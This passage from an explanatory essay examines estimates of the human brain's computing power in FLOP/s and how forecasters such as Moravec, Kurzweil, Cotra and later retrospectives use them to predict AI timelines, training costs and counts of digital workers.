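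There is little reason to believe this assumption. A trillion FLOP/s for every 1.7 billion TEPS means the computers could perform about 590 floating-point operations in the time they took to follow one edge. Applying this ratio to the brain means assuming 590 FLOPs per synaptic event, about six times Carlsmith's highest value. The ratio comes from the design of supercomputers, not from anything in the brain. Designers built these machines to do well at dense calculations, and most of their arithmetic capacity sits idle while they follow edges.

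The ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS also changes as computers do. If a machine's TEPS grew only as fast as the memory bandwidth of Epoch AI's chips, and its FLOP/s grew as fast as theirs, the ratio would rise about 3.6-fold in ten years. The same method would then give a brain estimate about 3.6 times as high, even though brains had not changed.

AI Impacts hoped that measuring communication would provide a fairly independent check on other estimates. The TEPS score is useful because it gives the minimum communication a computer would need to simulate every spike at every synapse. But the conversion to FLOP/s is hardly independent, because it starts with the same count of synaptic events as Carlsmith's estimate and replaces his 1 to 100 FLOPs per event with a number taken from supercomputers.

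### Do brains perform FLOPs at all?

Some critics think all such comparisons are meaningless because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. One reader argued this in a comment on AI Impacts' page, saying that FLOP/s measure only one part of a processor, the floating-point unit, and that a program can keep a processor fully busy while hardly using it. The reader added that this unit typically takes as long to divide zero by one as to divide two long decimals, whereas some problems may be far easier than others for a biological system.

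The reader's best argument, like Carlsmith's comparison with a hurricane, is that a system can be hard to simulate without computing much itself. Simulating a few large molecules and the couple of thousand smaller ones around them takes a powerful computer, but the molecules do no more useful computation than a Z80, a simple 1970s microprocessor that a cheap modern chip can imitate perfectly.

Carlsmith can accept all of this because he asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do the same tasks, not whether the brain performs anything like a FLOP. Objections that the brain is analog, is noisy or has no clock don't refute his estimate, though they may be reasons to raise or lower it.

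His reply doesn't support the claim that a chip is equivalent to a brain, and the critics are right about that use of the number. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, it doesn't follow that the brain does 10^15 of anything per second, or that a chip with that speed has the same capacity as a brain.

The reply also depends on Carlsmith's assumption that a powerful enough conventional computer could perform any cognitive task that people can. He notes that some philosophers and scientists, including Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, have disputed this. If they were right about even one task, no number of FLOP/s would be enough for it. Carlsmith doesn't defend the assumption, but points out that it is widely shared among scientists.

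The idea that neurons compute dates from 1943, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). That year, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations. Real neurons are much more varied than that, so the brain's basic operations may not look like logic or arithmetic.

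Even if the brain performs operations like FLOPs, they might be hard to recognise. In a 2017 study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, they found interesting patterns that didn't explain how the chip processes information. Neuroscientists' failure to find anything like a FLOP in the brain is therefore only weak evidence that nothing of the kind is there. Because of that failure, nobody can check a FLOP/s estimate against a count of the brain's own operations.

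Without such a check, experts' estimates depend heavily on where they start. Some of those Carlsmith consulted began with simple models that had worked fairly well and wanted evidence before adding more detail. Others began with the brain's full biological complexity and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. Carlsmith thought that anyone who demanded proof before leaving out detail was unlikely to get it with present knowledge.

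## How the estimates are used to forecast machine intelligence

Forecasters use estimates of the brain's FLOP/s to predict when computers will match it. The first such forecasts needed only the brain estimate and the price trend of computing. Later forecasters added the computation needed to train a machine, and some now use the brain estimate to calculate how many artificial minds or workers the world's chips could run. An error in the estimate usually moves the predicted date by a few years, but it changes the number of minds or workers proportionally.

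### Waiting for the $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) asked when a computer capable of the 10^14 instructions per second he had derived from the retina would cost about $1,000. He thought the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain's power, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, so he didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to make one artificial person when millions of people already existed.

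Computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. A typical AI program of 1998 ran on about 5 × 10^8 instructions per second. To match the brain's estimated 10^14, it needed 200,000 times as much, or 17.6 doublings. These would take until about 2016 at one doubling per year, 2024 at one every 18 months and 2033 at one every two years. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach the brain's capacity before 2030.

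Moravec's earlier dates had slipped repeatedly. He recalls that in the early 1970s he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second and thought an Apollo-scale effort could match it in about ten years. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* also gives ten years for closing a millionfold gap. By the mid-1980s he expected 10^13 operations per second to cost $10,000 by 2020 or 2030. His 1998 target required ten times the computing for a tenth of the price, but the date hardly moved because prices had begun to fall faster.

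Ray Kurzweil used a higher brain figure and a steeper trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he fitted a formula to a century of calculating machines:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11.

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is about 4.5, so log₁₀ S is about 16 and $1,000 buys about 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for one brain. By the same formula, in 2037 one cent buys as much computing as one brain, and in 2049 $1,000 buys as much as 10 billion brains.

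Kurzweil paired his 1999 figure of 2 × 10^16 with an even earlier date. He repeated the figure in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), where he expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by around 2020 and people to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. He added that he might be off by a year or two. A list of his predictions in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, gives 2030 as the year when machines will match human intelligence "in range and subtlety".

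Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, also depends on the brain figure. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected the world to spend $10^12 a year on computing by the early 2030s, when $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second. Each year's new computers would then perform 10^26 calculations per second, as many as all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, a year's production would have a billion times that capacity.

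Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $999, has a peak speed of about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and just over 10^14 with 16-bit numbers. The rest of the computer costs extra, and chips run below their peak speed in practice, but he had allowed until 2030. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was much too optimistic. Two years later, the same card was about 90 times too slow for his target with 16-bit numbers and nearly 180 times too slow with 32-bit numbers.

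Their forecasts for AI itself are harder to judge. Moravec expected machines to master chess and theorem-proving first, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. Machines beat people at chess long before they could handle objects as well as people do, but they learned to hold a conversation earlier than his order suggests.

### How far an error moves the date

If the price of computing halves at a steady rate, an error in the brain figure moves the forecast by

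delay = halving time × log₂(size of the error).

A tenfold error is 3.3 halvings and a millionfold error is about 20. The table gives the delay in years:

| Time for the price to halve | Tenfold error | 10,000-fold error | Millionfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | 13 | 20 |
| 2 years | 6.6 | 27 | 40 |
| 2.5 years | 8.3 | 33 | 50 |

This is why forecasters with very different estimates of the brain's speed could arrive at similar dates. Kurzweil's formula gives 2013 for a brain of 10^13 calculations per second and 2026 for one of 10^17, so Carlsmith's entire range from counting synaptic events shifts the date by only 13 years. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used 10^17, a thousand times Moravec's figure, and still argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

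A millionfold error would change the conclusion. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the voltages and ion channels in each part of every neuron in the brain would take 10^22 FLOP/s, a million times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. If a machine needed that much detail, it would arrive 20 to 50 years later at the rates in the table.

A wrong assumption about the price trend can cause errors just as large. Kurzweil's target was a fixed number of calculations per second, so he missed it only because computing got cheaper more slowly than he expected. The price would have to halve another 6.5 times to make up the remaining factor of 90, which would take about 16 years at 2.5 years per halving.

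### From running a machine to training one

A computer fast enough to run a human-like program still needs the program. Developers now create AI programs by training them, which takes far more computation than running them for a few seconds. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. A $1,000 card working at 10^14 FLOP/s would need about 6,300 years to perform that many operations.

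Moravec foresaw part of this. He expected supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's processing power to learn from large collections of examples, and manufacturers to copy the results into many robots. That expectation undermines his argument that nobody would use a supercomputer to make one artificial person. A company that trains one model can run any number of copies, so it can afford to spend far more than $1,000.

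Carlsmith noted that the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it, and that this relationship was central to Open Philanthropy's interest in his brain estimate. *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 the organisation asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her draft of more than 200 pages, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, concerns transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's.

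Cotra asked how many FLOPs it would take to train a single transformative model with 2020 methods, and in which year a developer could afford them. To answer the first question, she used biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation training requires. Epoch AI's 2022 summary describes six of them.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain that takes 32 years to mature performs

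10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOPs.

*Simplified bio anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* repeats the calculation with 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s and gets 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Cotra's own numbers were much higher. Epoch AI reports them as about 10^27 FLOP from the brain figures, with a median of about 10^28 after adjustments. A brain figure of 10^15 FLOP/s would give only about 10^24 FLOP, so the 10^27 probably already includes a factor of about a thousand for machines learning less efficiently than people. Cotra thought the low figures were implausible, partly because engineers' products usually perform worse than their natural counterparts. The low figures also implied that a project as large as AlphaStar, an AI program that played StarCraft, had a substantial chance of being transformative, and AlphaStar clearly wasn't.

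Three other anchors start with a neural network that does as much computation per "subjective second" as a brain does per second. A subjective second is the time the network takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. Cotra used existing networks to estimate how many parameters such a network would have and how many examples it would need to learn from.

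She then had to decide how long each example would be, which she called the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. If the model answers yes-or-no questions about a sentence, one sentence may be enough. If it runs a business, the results of a change might not show for months. If a model uses 10^16 FLOPs per subjective second and needs 10^14 examples, training takes 10^30 FLOPs when each example lasts one second, and 10^36 when each lasts a million seconds, or about 12 days. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and called this her largest source of uncertainty.

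The genome anchor also assumes a brain's worth of computation per subjective second, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, somewhat under a billion. Evolution adjusts a genome according to how whole lives turn out, so Cotra paired this anchor with very long horizons.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, so it hardly depends on the estimate for the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. If neurons appeared about 600 million years (2 × 10^16 seconds) ago, her total of 10^41 FLOPs implies about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal.

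| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOPs to train |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 15% | 10^32 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 |
| Neural network, horizon up to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, horizon up to 32 years | 20% | 10^37 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. The weights are her judgments, and each anchor covers a wide range of values.

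For the second part of the question, she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. She also assumed that after 2025 the most anyone would spend on a training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's gross domestic product. Together, these assumptions gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

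Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, and had seen AI progress faster than she expected.

### Training runs set against the anchors

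When Cotra wrote her report, the most advanced language model was GPT-3, which had taken about 10^23 FLOPs to train. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 20 times the simple lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOPs, and that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 500 times that figure (5 × 10^26). Both estimates are approximate because neither developer has published the number.

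Grok 4 couldn't do everything an adult can, even after all this training. The simple lifetime figure is therefore too low for the methods developers use. Assuming a faster brain doesn't easily fix this, because a brain running at 10^17 FLOP/s would perform 10^26 FLOPs in 32 years, and Grok 4's training used five times as many. The most likely explanation is that developers' methods get less out of each operation than a child's brain does. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and learns by acting in the world as well as from words.

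Grok 4's training compute is still below Cotra's higher anchors. It would have to be 20 times as large to reach her adjusted lifetime median, 200,000 times as large to reach the lowest neural-network anchor and 60 million times as large to reach the middle one. However, her figures assume 2020 algorithms, and algorithms had improved enough by 2025 that each FLOP achieved much more.

### Does the brain say anything about how AI will be built?

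Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is almost no guide to the amount an AI system needs. As an analogy, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

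Yudkowsky also doubted that more computation can make up for missing knowledge at a predictable rate. *Bio Anchors*, an index of writing on the dispute, reproduces his example of AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players of the board game Go in 2015 and 2016. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, matching AlphaGo with 2006 methods should have taken roughly 8 to 16 times as much computation. But in 2006 researchers had only just begun to publish ways of training networks with many layers. He thought the ideas missing in 2006 reduced the computation needed by far more than a factor of 16, and he expected further discoveries to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant in the same way.

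Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, had written in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Cotra's forecast was the one he found most informative, with some caveats. He replied to Yudkowsky that it was more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. Epoch AI's summary similarly treats the year in which developers can afford to train one enormous model as a soft upper limit, because this is an unusually brute-force route to AI and a cleverer method would produce it sooner.

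This reply only partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. It gives up the claim that biology can identify the most likely year, though many readers used the report for that purpose. It also assumes that brute-force training would work if developers could afford enough of it. That assumption looks less speculative now than it did in 2021, since larger training runs have kept producing more capable models.

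It is also unclear how much the calculation adds to a forecaster's own judgment. One forecaster replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own and got a median of about 2030. If the same framework can give 2030 or 2050, a sceptic can say that people choose inputs to suit a date they already believe. The forecaster denied this and said working with the model had changed his intuitions.

### The input that erred most

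*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, concludes that Cotra was right about most things but that her forecast for transformative AI was about twenty years too late. Nobody had built transformative AI by then, so the retrospective compares her forecast with what people expected in 2026, when most estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Her forecast could still turn out to be right.

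The retrospective relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's version added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared both sets of assumptions with Epoch AI's data on what had happened since 2020.

He measured progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. They had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 1.3-fold, and on a logarithmic scale that underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth. Most of the rest came from developers lengthening their training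 runs, which the earlier models did not include.

Over five years, effective compute grows about 600-fold at 3.6 times a year and about 140,000-fold at 10.7 times a year. The second total is more than 200 times the first, so using the wrong rate for five years matters as much as a 200-fold error in the amount of training required.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that classify pictures. By 2019, the best program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet needed in 2012 to reach the same accuracy, a halving every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities a transformative model needs. Later research found that the AlexNet test could instead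 understate progress. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and progress can look ten times slower on an easy task than on a hard one because researchers have already found most of the easy task's improvements.

Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox ran it with Epoch AI's numbers. A rough calculation with Cotra's anchors gives similar dates. Algorithmic efficiency improving threefold a year for five years makes one FLOP in 2025 equivalent to about 240 in 2020, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOPs with 2020 algorithms. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, training runs would reach the three neural-network medians in about 2028, 2030 and 2033, and the evolution anchor in 2037. But sustaining that growth requires developers to keep increasing their spending at the recent pace, which gets harder as the bills grow.

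The choice of anchor matters surprisingly little. According to the retrospective, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified a more serious weakness: Cotra gave ranges for the biological quantities but single values for core trends such as algorithmic progress, which understated the uncertainty in the forecast.

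Yudkowsky's prediction of a new kind of AI had not come true by early 2026, when developers were still mostly enlarging and refining the methods of 2020. But the retrospective gives him credit for arguing that AI would come before 2050 in any case, because researchers would look for something better if existing methods were too slow.

### Counting minds and workers

Economists and philosophers also use brain figures to convert computing power into a population. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might automate the economy, cites Moravec and Cotra as inspirations. In the model, investment pays for chips and better algorithms. More training lets AI do a larger share of economic tasks, and more computation for running AI supplies more digital workers to do them. Some of the extra output then goes back into chips.

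The model converts chips into workers by assuming an amount of computation per worker. It starts with a brain figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs a year, and raises this about 30-fold, to 10^24 a year, for the hardest tasks. If the true brain figure were 10^17 FLOP/s, the same chips would supply a hundredth as many workers, and the model's simulated investors would have less reason to buy more chips.

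*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts the number of AI systems with traits that might lead people to give them moral consideration, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. Shiller leaves open whether these systems would be conscious. He makes one estimate by adding up likely uses, such as virtual friends and assistants, and another by projecting the supply of AI chips and converting it into a number of minds, taking 10^15 FLOP/s as equivalent to one human brain. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

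The estimate of the brain's computing power affects only Shiller's second method. He thinks demand will probably limit the number of digital minds more than computing power will. If each mind needed 10^13 FLOP/s, computers could run a hundred times as many as at 10^15, but people wouldn't necessarily want a hundred times as many virtual friends. At 10^17, computers could run only a hundredth as many, and a shortage of chips could become the limit.

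Sharma estimates how many human brains would match the computing power used for AI in 2024. Data centres used an average of about 4.7 × 10^10 watts that year. He assumes that 5–30% of their computing was for AI and that computers perform 10^12 operations per joule, and he allows for cooling and other overheads. This gives 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brains at his figure of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain.

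Other forecasters ask how many AI workers a developer could run on the chips it used for training. Suppose training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOPs over 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months. The chips would have averaged 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, enough to run 50,000 workers at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

The table shows how these results and the earlier forecasts change with the brain figure. The results for the neural-network anchor are based on the assumption that a model with more parameters needs proportionally more training examples. If the brain figure is 100 times as high, each example takes 100 times as much computation and the model needs 100 times as many examples, so training takes 10,000 times as much computation.

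| Result | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year on Kurzweil's curve when $1,000 buys a brain | 2013 | 2020 | 2026 |
| Simple lifetime anchor, FLOPs | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Middle neural-network anchor, FLOPs | 3 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^38 |
| FLOPs per worker per year | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Brains' worth of AI computing in 2024 | 180 million to 1.1 billion | 1.8 to 11 million | 18,000 to 110,000 |
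| Workers on the chips that trained Grok 4 | 5 million | 50,000 | 500 |

Even the 10,000-fold change in the neural-network anchor moves its forecast date by only about four years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or seven years at Cotra's slower rate. But estimates of how many brains the world's AI computing could match in 2024 range from the population of a small town to more than a tenth of the world's population. These counts assume that the chips have enough memory and bandwidth, so the true numbers may be lower.

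A developer that already has a capable model can skip the brain figure and measure how many copies its chips run and how much work each copy does. The brain figure is mainly useful for guessing the computing needs of systems that nobody has built yet.

### Forecasting from what AI can already do

By 2026, many forecasters had largely stopped basing their forecasts on the brain. They could instead follow the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It differs from Cotra's horizon length, which describes training, but both reflect the idea that long tasks are harder for AI.

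Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends this trend. If the time horizon doubles every 170 days, models will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The horizon would double 8.6 times in that period, growing almost 400-fold. If a month is about 167 working hours, the starting horizon is therefore roughly 26 minutes. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for 80% reliability at 4.2 months, at which rate the same growth would take three years.

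The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's measurements to predict when a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Its model uses the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to reach that point, whereas Cotra used the biological anchors to estimate the compute needed. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also uses evidence on how much AI speeds up its developers' work and how much revenue it brings in. The update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier.

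Forecasters who extrapolate the trend in task lengths don't have to guess how much computation a synaptic event represents, but they still have to decide how long a task AI must complete before it transforms the economy or speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project guessed that serious self-improvement would require AI to complete tasks a few weeks to a few months long. METR can't yet test whether models are approaching that level, because it considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.
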